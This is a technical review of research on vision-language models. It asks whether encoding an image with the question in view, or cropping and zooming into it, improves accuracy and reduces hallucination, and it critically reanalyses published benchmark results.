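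iGVLM changes every layer of the encoder but keeps an unchanged copy beside it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *iGVLM* (not the group that made LLaVA), first compress the instruction into a single vector with CLIP's text encoder, which cuts off anything beyond 77 tokens. That vector then adjusts the features by adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN. Han and colleagues use the same technique in AdaLoop and give an explicit formula for it:

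$$h \leftarrow h + (1 + \alpha) \odot f\big((1 + \gamma) \odot \text{LN}(h) + \beta\big) .$$

Here $h$ is a patch vector, LN brings its numbers to a standard mean and spread, $f$ is the layer's attention or its small network, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The question determines the scale $\gamma$, the shift $\beta$ and the strength $\alpha$. For example, if the number that responds to lettering is 0.5 for a patch on a sign and −0.1 for a patch of road, then $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ turn these into 1.2 and 0, which doubles the gap between them from 0.6 to 1.2. Like TGIF's weights, the scale and shift are the same for every patch, but they change what the encoder computes next, including which patches attend to which others.

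The second branch of iGVLM is the original encoder without the instruction. If $y_{ct}$ stands for the adjusted features and $y_0$ for the original ones, the language model's connector receives

$$y_I = \mathcal{Z}(\text{Norm}(y_{ct})) + y_0 ,$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a trained matrix that starts at zero. Training therefore begins from ordinary LLaVA features. The price is a second pass through the encoder, which lowers the speed of the 7-billion-parameter model from 13.5 to 11.1 iterations per second.

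New modules can also help for reasons unrelated to the question. Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on six kinds of visual puzzle, such as tracing a path or counting shapes. The model solved 49.9% of the puzzles without AdaLN, 57.8% with AdaLN modules that always received the same empty question, and 60.0% when the modules received the real question. (AdaLoop also runs some of the encoder's layers repeatedly, but these figures are for a single pass.) More than three-quarters of the gain came from the extra trained modules, so a comparison with an unmodified model would have greatly exaggerated the value of the question.

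### Has the encoder really dropped the detail?

Ruthardt and colleagues' experiments bear on the information argument because they compared adding text inside the encoder with adding it after the last layer. In one test, an image editor placed small objects, such as a fruit bowl, in photographs of the same kind of scene. The task was to find another photograph of that kind of scene with the same object, and random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The encoders were MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 and SigLIP, which were also in the earlier comparisons of encoders in LLaVA.

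| Where the text enters | MAE | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.8% | 38.3% | 43.7% |
| After the last layer | 41.0% | 75.4% | 93.3% |
| Inside the encoder | 74.9% | 91.3% | 96.0% |

Without text, DINOv2 mostly matched kitchens with kitchens. Its patch vectors must still have contained information about the fruit bowl, because a module that received the text only after DINOv2 had finished found the right photograph 93.3% of the time. The text was needed to use that information, but supplying it inside the encoder rather than afterwards added only 2.7 points.

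With MAE, text inside the encoder worked far better than a module after the last layer. The encoder's final features may have lost fine detail, or the detail may have been there but the module couldn't extract it. The second explanation is plausible because MAE is trained to reconstruct images from its features, which favors keeping fine detail. The scores can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the difference may not matter, because a language model would have the same difficulty with such features.

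Putting text inside the encoder had a clearer advantage for finer distinctions, even with DINOv2. When the task was to use a detailed description to tell a particular mug or shoe from others of its kind, the score was 29.6 without text, 36.6 with text added after the last layer and 58.1 with text inside the encoder. The advantage disappeared when the text was only a general word such as "mug". A good encoder's output may therefore already be enough to answer "Is there a chair?", and the case for conditioning the encoder is stronger for questions about small differences.

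None of this involves a language model. LLaVA's language model has many more layers for extracting detail than SteerViT's late module did, so text inside the encoder should be less of an advantage in a vision-language model than it was in these results.

### In the pixels

The question can enter earliest through the image itself. Ganz and colleagues describe how Pix2Struct, a 2023 model for documents and screenshots, adds the question as a header at the top of the image. The encoder processes the header's patches along with all the others. Because the encoder has no causal mask, every part of the image can attend to the question from the first layer, without any new module.

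This works only if the encoder can recognize text. Pix2Struct's training concentrated on text in images, and Ganz and colleagues expect the method to work less well on ordinary photographs with ordinary encoders. The header also takes up space in the image. Two rows of text would occupy 48 of the 576 patches in LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid, and a long question would need more.

### When the question is wrong about the image

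If the header reads "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", the image contains the words "baseball cap" even if the batter is wearing a helmet. In the subtler designs, the question may similarly shift the helmet's features towards those of a cap, and the language model would then receive the assumption in the question as if it were visual evidence.

The data-processing inequality limits how much a query-conditioned encoder's features can contain about the image, but not about the question. It therefore doesn't rule out errors caused by the question, such as encoding a helmet as a cap because the user mentioned a cap. A query-independent encoder can also mistake a helmet for a cap, but the question can't be the cause.

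In the earlier example with odds, a prior of 3 to 1 for "yes" overrode visual evidence of 2 to 1 for "no", but not evidence of 4 to 1. A question that makes the helmet look more like a cap could weaken the 4 to 1 evidence to 2 to 1, turning a correct "no" into a false "yes". The question would then bias the answer through both the prior and the evidence that should have corrected the prior.

Something like this may be visible in one of Abhinandan and colleagues' illustrations. The question was whether an adult was chasing a child. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens in Qwen3-VL, and with the image first, some patches decoded to words such as "boy" and "running". With the question first, the same patches decoded to "ahead" and "chase", and the model got the answer wrong. Abhinandan and colleagues take this as a sign that the question usefully directs perception. But whether anyone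 was chasing anyone was the point in doubt, and "chase" could have reached those positions from the question without any support from the picture. (In the double-question prompt, the visual tokens were the same and the answer was right, so the altered tokens did not make the error inevitable.)

When Ruthardt and colleagues gave SteerViT text that named the wrong object, its success at finding matching photographs fell by 48.3 points, to roughly the level of DINOv2 without text, so the misleading prompt removed the benefit of conditioning. The test doesn't show whether the encoder also produced features of the absent object, which would matter for hallucination.

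Their training method gives some reason to worry about that. SteerViT learns to mark the patches that show whatever the text describes, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the share of patch $i$ that the object covers, and the predictions $p_i$ sum to one over the image. If the object is absent, every $y_i$ is zero and so is the loss, whatever the model predicts. Images without the object therefore can't teach SteerViT anything, and its predictions always have to point somewhere. QA-ViT, iGVLM and TGIF learn from the answers to questions instead. Their training can penalise a false "yes", but only if the data include enough questions about things that are absent.

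Query-conditioned encoding would also make such errors harder to trace. HalluScope could trace LLaVA's acceptance of false presuppositions to a stage after the encoder only because the visual tokens were the same for both questions. With $V(I \mid Q)$, the tokens differ between questions, so the same comparison can't rule out the encoder as the source.

One could test for the problem directly by running the encoder on photographs without a cap, once with a neutral question and once with the question about the logo. A simple classifier trained to detect caps from the visual features should give the same result both times. iGVLM would be convenient for this test because it already computes the features with and without the question before adding them together.

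## Does encoding the image with the question in view reduce hallucination?

Query-conditioned encoding usually makes models somewhat more accurate, but a model can become more accurate without hallucinating less. For example, a model that gets better at reading street signs will score higher on many benchmarks even if it describes objects that aren't in the image as often as before. The test of InstructBLIP with and without conditioning measures only accuracy. QA-ViT, iGVLM, TGIF and EMMA have results for both accuracy and hallucination, though QA-ViT's hallucination scores come from the iGVLM paper.

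### Gains in accuracy

Ganz and colleagues paired a CLIP encoder with each of three sizes of the language model Flan-T5, and trained each pairing with and without QA-ViT on the same data. They tested the models on VQAv2, the balanced question set that Goyal and colleagues built, and on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images.

| Language model | VQAv2, ordinary encoder | VQAv2, QA-ViT | Errors removed | TextVQA, ordinary encoder | TextVQA, QA-ViT | Errors removed |
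|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 66.5 | 71.7 | 16% | 40.2 | 45.0 | 8% |
| Flan-T5 large | 70.0 | 72.0 | 7% | 44.7 | 48.7 | 7% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.7 | 73.5 | 3% | 48.0 | 50.3 | 4% |

On VQAv2, the gain from QA-ViT falls from 5.2 points with the smallest language model to 0.8 with the largest. So for most of these questions, the ordinary features probably contained the needed information, which a stronger language model could extract. The gain on TextVQA shrinks more slowly. Ganz and colleagues expected this, because an encoder trained on captions is more likely to drop text that appears in the image, and a larger language model can't recover it. Adding QA-ViT to LLaVA-1.5, a much stronger model, raised VQAv2 from 79.7 to 80.5 and TextVQA from 57.4 to 59.1.

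Ganz and colleagues also ran a control that most papers on conditioned encoders lack. They kept QA-ViT's extra modules but gave them the same fixed text for every question. With Flan-T5 large, this version scored 70.1 on VQAv2 and 45.8 on TextVQA, so the question accounts for nearly all of the gain on VQAv2 and almost three-quarters of the gain on TextVQA. In Han and colleagues' similar test of AdaLoop, by contrast, the extra modules accounted for most of the gain. When the question entered QA-ViT's lower layers instead of its upper ones, the scores fell to 67.9 and 41.7, below those of the ordinary encoder.

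Dai and colleagues tested the same idea in the connector by training InstructBLIP without giving the question to its Q-Former. Scores fell on all five held-out benchmarks they report for this test. With Flan-T5 XL, the losses ranged from 2.5 points on GQA (questions about everyday scenes) to 7.6 on VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people). With Vicuna-7B, they ranged from 1.0 on GQA to 15.4 on iVQA (questions about videos).

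These losses are larger than QA-ViT's gains, but InstructBLIP depends more on its connector than LLaVA does. InstructBLIP's connector, the Q-Former, compresses the image into a few vectors and is the only part that Dai and colleagues trained at this stage. Without the question, the Q-Former can't learn to encode the image differently for each question, and the frozen language model can't learn to compensate. LLaVA's language model is trained along with the connector, so it can learn to compensate.

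A conditioned encoder may also help less when the connector is already conditioned on the question. QA-ViT raised BLIP-2's VQAv2 score by 2.1 points with Flan-T5 XL, but InstructBLIP's by only 0.3, and InstructBLIP's score on VizWiz fell by 0.1. InstructBLIP started with a higher score and had more training on instructions, so the connector may not explain the whole difference. On TextVQA the gains were closer, at 2.1 points for BLIP-2 and 1.2 for InstructBLIP.

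The comparison in *iGVLM* is the most useful because Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, QA-ViT and iGVLM the same training data, vision encoder and language model. With Vicuna-7B, the three scored 30.3%, 31.5% and 34.7% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMStar.

The 4.4-point gain is substantial, but it's doubtful how much of it comes from better vision. More than half comes from two of MMStar's six categories, logical reasoning (24.0% to 32.8%) and science and technology (13.6% to 19.6%). Fine-grained perception, where the case for $V(I \mid Q)$ is strongest, rose from 24.0% to 28.0%, the same score QA-ViT reached. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. LLaVA's 13.6% on science and technology is too far below that for lack of knowledge alone to explain it. Some of its answers may have been in the wrong format, and iGVLM may have made fewer such mistakes.

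Liu and colleagues also removed AdaLN, the part through which the instruction adjusts the encoder's layers, from the version with 13 billion parameters. It still scored 35.1% on MMStar, compared with 36.4% for the full model and 32.8% for LLaVA. About two-thirds of the gain therefore seems to come from something other than the instruction, such as the second branch and its extra trained parameters. (They list the same number of parameters with and without AdaLN, so it's unclear exactly what they removed.)

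The differences were mostly smaller on the other benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter models scored 78.5, 79.0 and 79.1 on VQAv2, and 50.0, 51.3 and 52.5 on VizWiz.

### Several questions about one image

If conditioning lets an encoder adapt to each question, the benefit should be easiest to find when a model answers several different questions about one image. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for this, MM4, with 180 images and four multiple-choice questions for each. They count the images for which a model answers at least one, two, three or all four questions correctly. In one example, the first two questions differ only in the order of the options, which helps detect a model's bias toward a particular letter.

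They report that iGVLM's advantage grows as the standard gets stricter, but their counts support this only for the strictest standard. The last column here adds up the other four. This gives the total number of correct answers because an image with, for example, three correct answers appears in exactly three of the counts.

| Model | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | All 4 | Correct answers out of 720 |
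|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 3B | 165 | 130 | 82 | 27 | 404 |
| iGVLM, 3B | 164 | 124 | 78 | 29 | 395 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 157 | 113 | 61 | 13 | 344 |
| iGVLM, 7B | 161 | 109 | 58 | 17 | 345 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 161 | 113 | 77 | 18 | 369 |
| iGVLM, 13B | 161 | 117 | 71 | 23 | 372 |

iGVLM got all four questions right for two to five more images than LLaVA, but at all three sizes it got at least three right for fewer images. The totals are almost the same for the two larger sizes, and LLaVA's is slightly higher for the smallest. QA-ViT's totals, 340 at 7B and 367 at 13B, are no better. MM4 is small, so it can't rule out a modest benefit, but it provides no good evidence of one.

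### POPE with matched training

The best-controlled evidence on hallucination comes from the same matched models. With Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.5 scored 85.4 on POPE, QA-ViT 85.7 and iGVLM 85.9. With Vicuna-13B, the scores were 85.4, 85.8 and 86.1. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, LLaVA scored 84.5 and iGVLM 84.6.

The conditioned models scored higher in every comparison, which would be a little surprising if conditioning did nothing. But a gain of half a point on POPE's 9,000 questions is only 45 answers, or about 3% of LLaVA's errors. Xu and colleagues removed about one error in seven by switching to a stronger query-independent encoder. Two alternative designs for iGVLM's conditioning scored 85.4 and 85.8, so the choice of design can erase the whole gain. A second training run might erase it too. Liu and colleagues give only one score for each model, so we can't tell whether iGVLM invented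 fewer objects or overlooked fewer.

### TGIF's larger gain

Lin and colleagues report a much larger improvement on POPE for TGIF, which mixes the encoder's layers in proportions that depend on the question. Average accuracy was 81.04% for LLaVA-1.5 and 87.91% for TGIF. By these figures, TGIF removed more than a third of the errors, compared with 3% for iGVLM.

The main problem is the baseline. Liu and colleagues report 85.4 for the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, more than four points higher. The gap may come from sampling the answers instead of using greedy decoding. Lin and colleagues' F1 scores for LLaVA match those that Leng and colleagues obtained by sampling, and are about six points lower than those that LLaVA's makers obtained with greedy decoding.

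| POPE version | LLaVA-1.5, Lin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, sampled | LLaVA-1.5, greedy | TGIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.3 | 81.3 | 87.3 | 89.1 |
| Popular | 80.1 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| Adversarial | 77.6 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 85.6 |

If TGIF's answers were generated with greedy decoding, its F1 gain over a comparable LLaVA model is 1.4 to 1.8 points, not 7.5 to 8. The rest of the larger gain would come from the decoding rule.

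Lin and colleagues' own experiments support this reading. They trained versions that use the same layers for every question. The version that uses only late layers is close to LLaVA's normal design. Its F1 on adversarial POPE was 0.847, almost the same as LLaVA's greedy score and just under TGIF's 0.856. This version therefore gains 7 of the 8 points that separate TGIF from the baseline on adversarial POPE, without using the question to choose its layers.

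Lin and colleagues also list two earlier methods, DenseConnector and MMFuser, which combine several layers without using the question. They scored 86.60% and 86.30% on POPE. TGIF beat DenseConnector by 1.3 points on POPE and 0.6 on ScienceQA, but DenseConnector did slightly better on the other three benchmarks in the comparison.

### Better discrimination, or more "no" answers?

A small gain in F1 could still matter if TGIF were better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, but F1 can also change because a model answers "yes" more or less often. Using only early layers, the model had a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.632 on adversarial POPE, so it rarely reported an absent object but missed more than a third of those present. Using only late layers, it had a precision of 0.800 and a recall of 0.899.

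Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, offers a way to separate the two effects. Suppose the model computes a score for how strongly an object seems to be present and answers "yes" when the score is above some cut-off. If the scores for present and for absent objects both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in units of that spread, is

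$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower cut-off raises both recall and the false-alarm rate but leaves $d'$ unchanged. TGIF's recall was 83.2% and its false-alarm rate works out at 11.2%, so its $d'$ is 0.962 + 1.214 = 2.18. The other values below come from Lin and colleagues' precision and recall in the same way.

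| Layers used | Misses | False alarms | F1 | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 36.8% | 2.4% | 0.763 | 2.31 |
| Middle only | 27.5% | 4.5% | 0.819 | 2.30 |
| Late only | 10.1% | 22.5% | 0.847 | 2.03 |
| All, in equal parts | 29.3% | 3.2% | 0.813 | 2.40 |
| TGIF | 16.8% | 11.2% | 0.856 | 2.18 |

TGIF halved the late-layer version's false alarm rate, from 22.5% to 11.2%, but raised the miss rate from 10.1% to 16.8%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from answering "no" more often, although TGIF also distinguishes present from absent objects slightly better.

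The equal mixture of all layers separates present from absent objects even better, without using the question. Its F1 is lower only because it answers "yes" to 37% of the questions, when half of the objects are present. With the best cut-off for answering "yes", it should reach about 88% accuracy, compared with TGIF's 86.0%.

This calculation is rough because the scores may not follow normal distributions and some of POPE's labels are wrong. Correcting for wrong labels at the rates Neuhaus and Hein found leaves the equal mixture ahead, but puts TGIF slightly behind the late-layer version. Lin and colleagues could check the calculation directly by adding a constant to the equal-mixture model's logit for "yes" until the model answers "yes" as often as TGIF does.

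TGIF may hardly use the question on POPE, because POPE's questions differ only in the name of the object. If the router responds mainly to the type of question, TGIF behaves on POPE much like a fixed mixture that suits yes/no questions. One could test this by replacing the router's weights with their average over all POPE questions. If the score stayed the same, adjusting the weights to the object's name would not be improving it.

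Lin and colleagues' second router, which also receives a summary of the image, did better or worse than the text-only router depending on the benchmark. It scored 86.26% on POPE, about a point less than the text-only router trained under the same settings. But on HallusionBench, which uses charts, illusions and altered images, it scored 57.31%, compared with 49.95% for the text-only router and 46.90% for LLaVA. Because Lin and colleagues preferred the text-only router partly for its POPE score, that score is a slightly optimistic estimate of its performance.

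On MMRel, a set of yes/no questions about relations between objects, TGIF raised accuracy from 61.0% to 63.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.5% to 75.4% with the 13-billion-parameter one. The second gain, the largest in Lin and colleagues' results, comes mostly from questions about where objects are. On real photographs, accuracy on these questions rose from 56.0% to 75.7%, but accuracy on comparisons, such as which object is larger, fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. It's hard to say how much of either change reflects better use of the image without counts of "yes" and "no" answers.

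### EMMA's smaller gain on matched data

*EMMA* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain on POPE than TGIF's, but against a sounder baseline. EMMA uses one linear layer to mix CLIP's encoding of the instruction into the finished visual tokens. With the same training data as LLaVA-1.5, it raised the POPE score from 86.10 to 87.27, which removed about one error in twelve, more than iGVLM did.

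When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a more complex cross-attention module, the POPE score fell to 79.73 and the GQA score fell from 62.78 to 49.33. They suspect overfitting, since a complex module is harder to train on only 1.2 million examples. The result suggests that adding the question can increase errors if the training isn't sufficient.

EMMA's clearest improvement was on MMVP, a benchmark of questions about pairs of photographs that CLIP encodes almost identically. The score rose from 24.7% to 34.0%, a gain of 14 pairs out of 150. EMMA works only on the encoder's finished output, so that output must still contain at least faint traces of the details that distinguish the photographs.

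But besides adding the instruction, EMMA's linear layer lets the visual tokens mix with one another, which LLaVA's connector doesn't. Ghazanfari and colleagues don't report a version with fixed text, the control that Ganz and colleagues used, so the mixing could explain some or all of the gain. The layer's weights give some reason to suspect this. They are much larger for visual tokens than for text tokens, and among the text tokens they are largest for the first few. The first text token is a marker that opens every instruction. CLIP's causal mask prevents that token from attending to later ones, so the text encoder computes the same vector for it each time, and any weight on it adds a constant that doesn't depend on the question.

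Ghazanfari and colleagues also report that EMMA hallucinated less than LLaVA on AMBER and on R-Bench, which covers relations between objects. They describe the gaps as significant on two of the four benchmarks. For their main experiments, however, they increased the fine-tuning data from 665,000 to 1.2 million examples. These comparisons probably used that version of EMMA, so the extra data could explain part of the difference.

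### What conditioning costs

With a query-independent encoder, a system can encode a photograph once and answer any number of questions about it. If the image comes first in the prompt, the system can also reuse the language model's calculations on the visual tokens, because the causal mask prevents later questions from changing them. A query-conditioned encoder produces different visual tokens for each question, so the language model has to repeat those calculations every time.

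The designs differ in how much of the encoder they must rerun when the question changes. QA-ViT changes only the upper layers, so it can store the lower layers' outputs. TGIF and EMMA can store the encoder's complete output and redo only the mixing. iGVLM can store the output of its frozen branch but must rerun the other branch from the first layer.

Encoding the image with the question in view adds a modest amount of computation for a single question. With Vicuna-7B, iGVLM processed 11.1 items a second, compared with 13.5 for LLaVA and 12.9 for QA-ViT. Training it took about 1.1 times as many GPU hours as training LLaVA. TGIF increased the time per answer by less than 1%.

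Conditioning can also damage the visual features. Liu and colleagues removed the frozen branch from the 13-billion-parameter iGVLM, so that the language model received only the adjusted features. The VQAv2 score fell from 80.2 to 60.2, and MMStar fell from 36.4% to 27.3%, close to chance. They conclude that the adjusted features need to be used alongside the original ones.

iGVLM may need its frozen second branch, but not every design does. QA-ViT has no second branch, yet it scored 79.9 on VQAv2 with the same language model and training data. The difference may arise because iGVLM multiplies its adjusted features by a matrix that starts at zero. If Liu and colleagues kept that starting point when they removed the frozen branch, the language model began training with no visual information.

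### Would a conditioned encoder accept a false presupposition?

If a batter is wearing a helmet, a question about the logo on his cap could cause a conditioned encoder to shift the helmet's features towards those of a cap. But the question could also bring out details that distinguish the two, which would help the model point out the mistake.

No published study appears to have tested this directly. The five models that Khayatan and colleagues evaluated on HalluScope all encode the image without the question. Adding InstructBLIP, which uses the question when extracting image features, would not isolate the effect, because it also differs from the others in its language model and training data.

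The POPE results are weak evidence against a large effect. A question such as "Is there a cap in the image?" also names an absent object, though it doesn't presuppose one. If the name alone made an encoder produce features of a cap, false alarms should rise and the score should tend to fall, but QA-ViT and iGVLM scored slightly higher than LLaVA. However, false alarms could have risen while misses fell by more. Training also includes many yes/no questions with the answer "no", from which a model can learn that the name of an object isn't evidence of its presence. It may not learn this for questions that presuppose an object, because the object is usually in the picture.

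In comparing EMMA with LLaVA, Ghazanfari and colleagues may have counted text as visual evidence. They found that the mutual information between a model's visual tokens and the correct answer was 1.5 times as high for EMMA, and they take this as a sign that its tokens contain more of what the answer requires. But EMMA's visual tokens also contain a copy of the instruction, and answers tend to repeat the question's words. A correct answer about a logo on a cap will probably mention the cap, so this measure would rise even if the tokens contained nothing more about the image.

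*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions with false premises, describes how such an error can develop in a model's written reasoning. The model searches for the absent object, finds something similar, and treats the resemblance as confirmation. In one case, the model described its candidate as "a newspaper or a large magazine" and, despite this uncertain description, continued as if it had found the object. A conditioned encoder could make the same kind of substitution in the visual features, where no written reasoning would reveal it. In another case, the model noted that there was no license plate and still gave the plate's position. The visual features can't explain that error, since the model had already established that the plate was missing.

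The effect of training data could easily be mistaken for an effect of the encoder. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points out that if every training question is about an object that is present, a model learns to accept whatever the question assumes. In its examples, models trained on such questions described a bicycle where there was a scooter, and oranges where there were strawberries. A model trained on descriptions of image regions named the real object and rejected the question. These are three selected examples without error rates, but the reasoning also applies to models with query-conditioned encoders.

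A direct test would need at least three models that start from the same weights and learn from the same data: one with an ordinary encoder, one with a conditioned encoder, and one with the same extra modules but fixed text in place of the question. The training data would need two versions, one with questions about absent objects and one without. Each model would answer HalluScope's presupposing questions and an equal number of similar questions about objects that are present. The second set is necessary because a model that rejected the premise of every question would get a perfect score on the first.

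The conditioned model also allows a sharper test, because the encoder and the language model can receive different texts. Let $R(q_e, q_l)$ be the share of false presuppositions that the model rejects when the encoder receives $q_e$ and the language model receives $q_l$. The effect that passes through the encoder is then

$$R(\text{neutral}, \text{loaded}) - R(\text{loaded}, \text{loaded}),$$

where "loaded" is the question about the logo and "neutral" is something like "Describe the image". If the model rejects 40% of false presuppositions with the neutral text and 25% with the loaded one, the question's effect on the encoder accounts for 15 points. The mismatch between the two texts could itself disturb the model, so the same swap should be run on questions about caps that are present. If the neutral text makes the model object 15 points more often there too, it has only made the model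 more likely to object in general.

LLaVA-1.5 would be a poor starting point, even though QA-ViT, iGVLM, TGIF and EMMA all have versions based on it. It rejects only 6.3% of HalluScope's false presuppositions, so any harm from conditioning would barely show. Qwen2.5-VL rejects 64.8%, so its score has room to rise or fall.

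## Can a model look at the image again once it has read the question?

QA-ViT and iGVLM change how the encoder processes a fixed set of pixels. The alternative is to leave the encoder as it is and let the question decide which pixels it gets next. The model first encodes the whole image. Then the model, or a search procedure attached to it, picks a region, cuts it out, enlarges it and puts it through the same encoder:

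$$r = g(V(I), Q), \qquad \text{answer} = h\big(V(I),\, V(I_r),\, Q\big).$$

Here $r$ is the region, $I_r$ is the enlarged crop, $g$ is whatever component selects the region, and $h$ is whatever component generates the answer. The encoder is still query-independent, because it produces the same features for a given crop whatever the question.

Suppose a street photograph is 1,344 pixels wide and high and includes a HOTEL sign that is 56 pixels wide and high. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, which reduces the sign to 14 by 14, the size of a single patch if it lines up with the grid. Each letter is then less than 3 pixels wide, probably too small to tell HOTEL from MOTEL. A 336-pixel square cropped around the sign from the original photograph needs no shrinking, so the sign covers 4 × 4 = 16 patches and each letter is about 11 pixels wide. A tighter crop of 168 pixels,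 enlarged to 336, spreads the sign over 8 × 8 = 64 patches.

The first crop recovers lost detail, because the encoder now gets 3,136 pixels of the sign instead of 196. The tighter crop spreads the same 3,136 pixels over more patches, which may make the letters easier to recognise but adds no information. Cropping can therefore recover detail lost in resizing, which conditioning inside the encoder can't do. The limit on later modules also doesn't apply to cropping, because the second encoding starts from the original pixels and not from $V(I)$.

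The model still chooses the region from its first encoding. That encoding is usually enough, because detecting a sign is much easier than reading it. If the first encoding has lost the sign, the model can only look where signs tend to be.

### Searching with a separate detector

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DyFo* (not the group that made POPE), add such a search to existing models without training them. DyFo, short for Dynamic Focus, pairs the vision-language model with a "visual expert", a program that finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes. The search keeps track of a focus $f = (I, T)$, which consists of an image region and a phrase for what to look for there. One step changes both:

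$$T^{i+1} = L(f^i, A^i), \qquad I^{i+1} = E(T^{i+1}, I^i, A^i).$$

The vision-language model $L$ writes a new phrase, such as "blue sign", and the expert $E$ returns the region that matches it. The action $A$ either narrows the focus to objects related to the question or widens it in case the last crop was too tight.

Since each focus can lead to several others, the possible searches form a tree. DyFo explores it by Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play Go:

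1. Starting from the whole image, the search repeatedly takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$S(f,a) + w \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(f)}{N(f,a)}} ,$$

where $S$ is the reward collected after that action so far, $N(f)$ counts visits to the focus, $N(f,a)$ counts visits to the branch, and $w$ is a fixed weight. With $w = 1$ and ten visits, a branch with a reward of 0.5 and eight visits gets 1.04, while one with a reward of 0.2 and two visits gets 1.27. The search tries the neglected branch next.

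2. At the end of a branch, it adds a new focus by trying an action at random.
3. The new focus earns a reward equal to its share of the image's area if the region and the phrase match, and zero if they don't.
4. The search adds this reward to every action that led there.
5. At the end, the model answers the question from each focus in the tree, and the answers vote with the rewards as weights.

Weighting votes by "effective area", Li and colleagues' term, is odd for a method meant to find small things. If the term simply means the size of the region, a crop with 2% of the image gets a vote of 0.02 and a crop with 30% gets 0.30. Fifteen tight crops of the sign would only tie with one wide view in which the sign is illegible. The weighting is meant to stop details from outweighing the context, but it must sometimes let wide crops outvote the one that contains the answer.

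In Liu and colleagues' comparison of iGVLM with other methods, DyFo slowed the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 13.5 items a second to 0.49, or about 2 seconds per question.

### Cropping as part of reasoning

Newer models search the image themselves. For example, the prompt in *Starve to Perceive* (2026) tells the model that it may request one to three regions at a time, each given by four pixel coordinates. A program then crops the requested regions and returns them as new images. Their visual tokens join the sequence, and the model continues reasoning.

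OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini as models that crop, enlarge and rotate images while reasoning, without separate specialised models. OpenAI reports a score of 95.7% on V\*, a test of small details in large photographs. It compares the two models with its earlier ones, so the improvement includes the effects of any other changes between them. OpenAI also says the models can perform unnecessary image operations and make basic perception errors. It has since withdrawn both from ChatGPT.

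Google's more recent *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* describes a model that writes and runs code to zoom in on an image. Google reports that turning on code execution improves results by 5–10% on most vision benchmarks. This at least compares the model with itself, but according to 9to5Google, Gemini 3 Flash also uses code for arithmetic, so some of the gain may come from more accurate calculations rather than from zooming.

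### Effects on fine detail

DyFo clearly helps on V\*, whose 191 photographs average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 48.7% to 59.2% and that of the stronger Qwen2-VL from 72.3% to 81.2%. LLaVA's whole gain came from questions about attributes such as colour and material, where correct answers rose from 50 to 72 out of 115. On questions about the relative position of two objects, correct answers fell from 43 to 41 out of 76, which is about what guessing would give. A crop around one object may leave out the other. But Qwen2-VL gained most on these questions, so cropping doesn't necessarily cause this problem.

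On the broader MMStar benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that DyFo raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's score from 30.3% to 33.0%. Fine-grained perception rose from 24.0% to 28.4%, slightly above iGVLM's 28.0%. Coarse perception, which concerns the image as a whole, fell from 58.8% to 54.8%. Nearly two-thirds of the net gain came from science and technology, where DyFo's score of 24.0% is still no better than guessing.

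The obvious check on models trained to zoom is to take away the zoom tool. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. The second test, HR-Bench 8K, uses photographs roughly 8,000 pixels wide.

| Model | V\*, with zoom | V\*, without | HR-Bench 8K, with zoom | HR-Bench 8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
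| DeepEyes | 81.8% | 83.8% | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| PixelReasoner | 82.5% | 79.9% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| CodeV | 80.6% | 77.7% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The tool made a difference of three points at most, and sometimes in the wrong direction. DeepEyes used it on practically every question.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Watch Closely*, reached a similar conclusion in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* by following two models through training. Before training, access to the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on six tests of fine detail from 48.4% to 42.2%. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already taught it to zoom, from 53.0% to 61.2%. After training with the tool, the two models scored 63.6% and 68.1% when tested without it. After training without the tool, they scored 64.4% and 67.8%. The models therefore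 learned mostly to answer better without the tool.

Ma and colleagues also examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL kept getting wrong. In 99 cases, the model had zoomed in. The crop was in the wrong place in 52 of these, and in another 37 it showed the answer but the model still got it wrong. In 82 of 100 sampled cases where the model hadn't zoomed in, it should have.

Zooming can do more than this. Zhao and colleagues trained their own model, FaithTWI, on questions that the model answered better when given the right crop. The same recipe without the tool shows how much the second look contributes:

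| | V\* | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 78.5% | 67.9% |
| Trained and tested without zoom | 86.9% | 70.6% |
| FaithTWI, with zoom | 90.1% | 77.3% |

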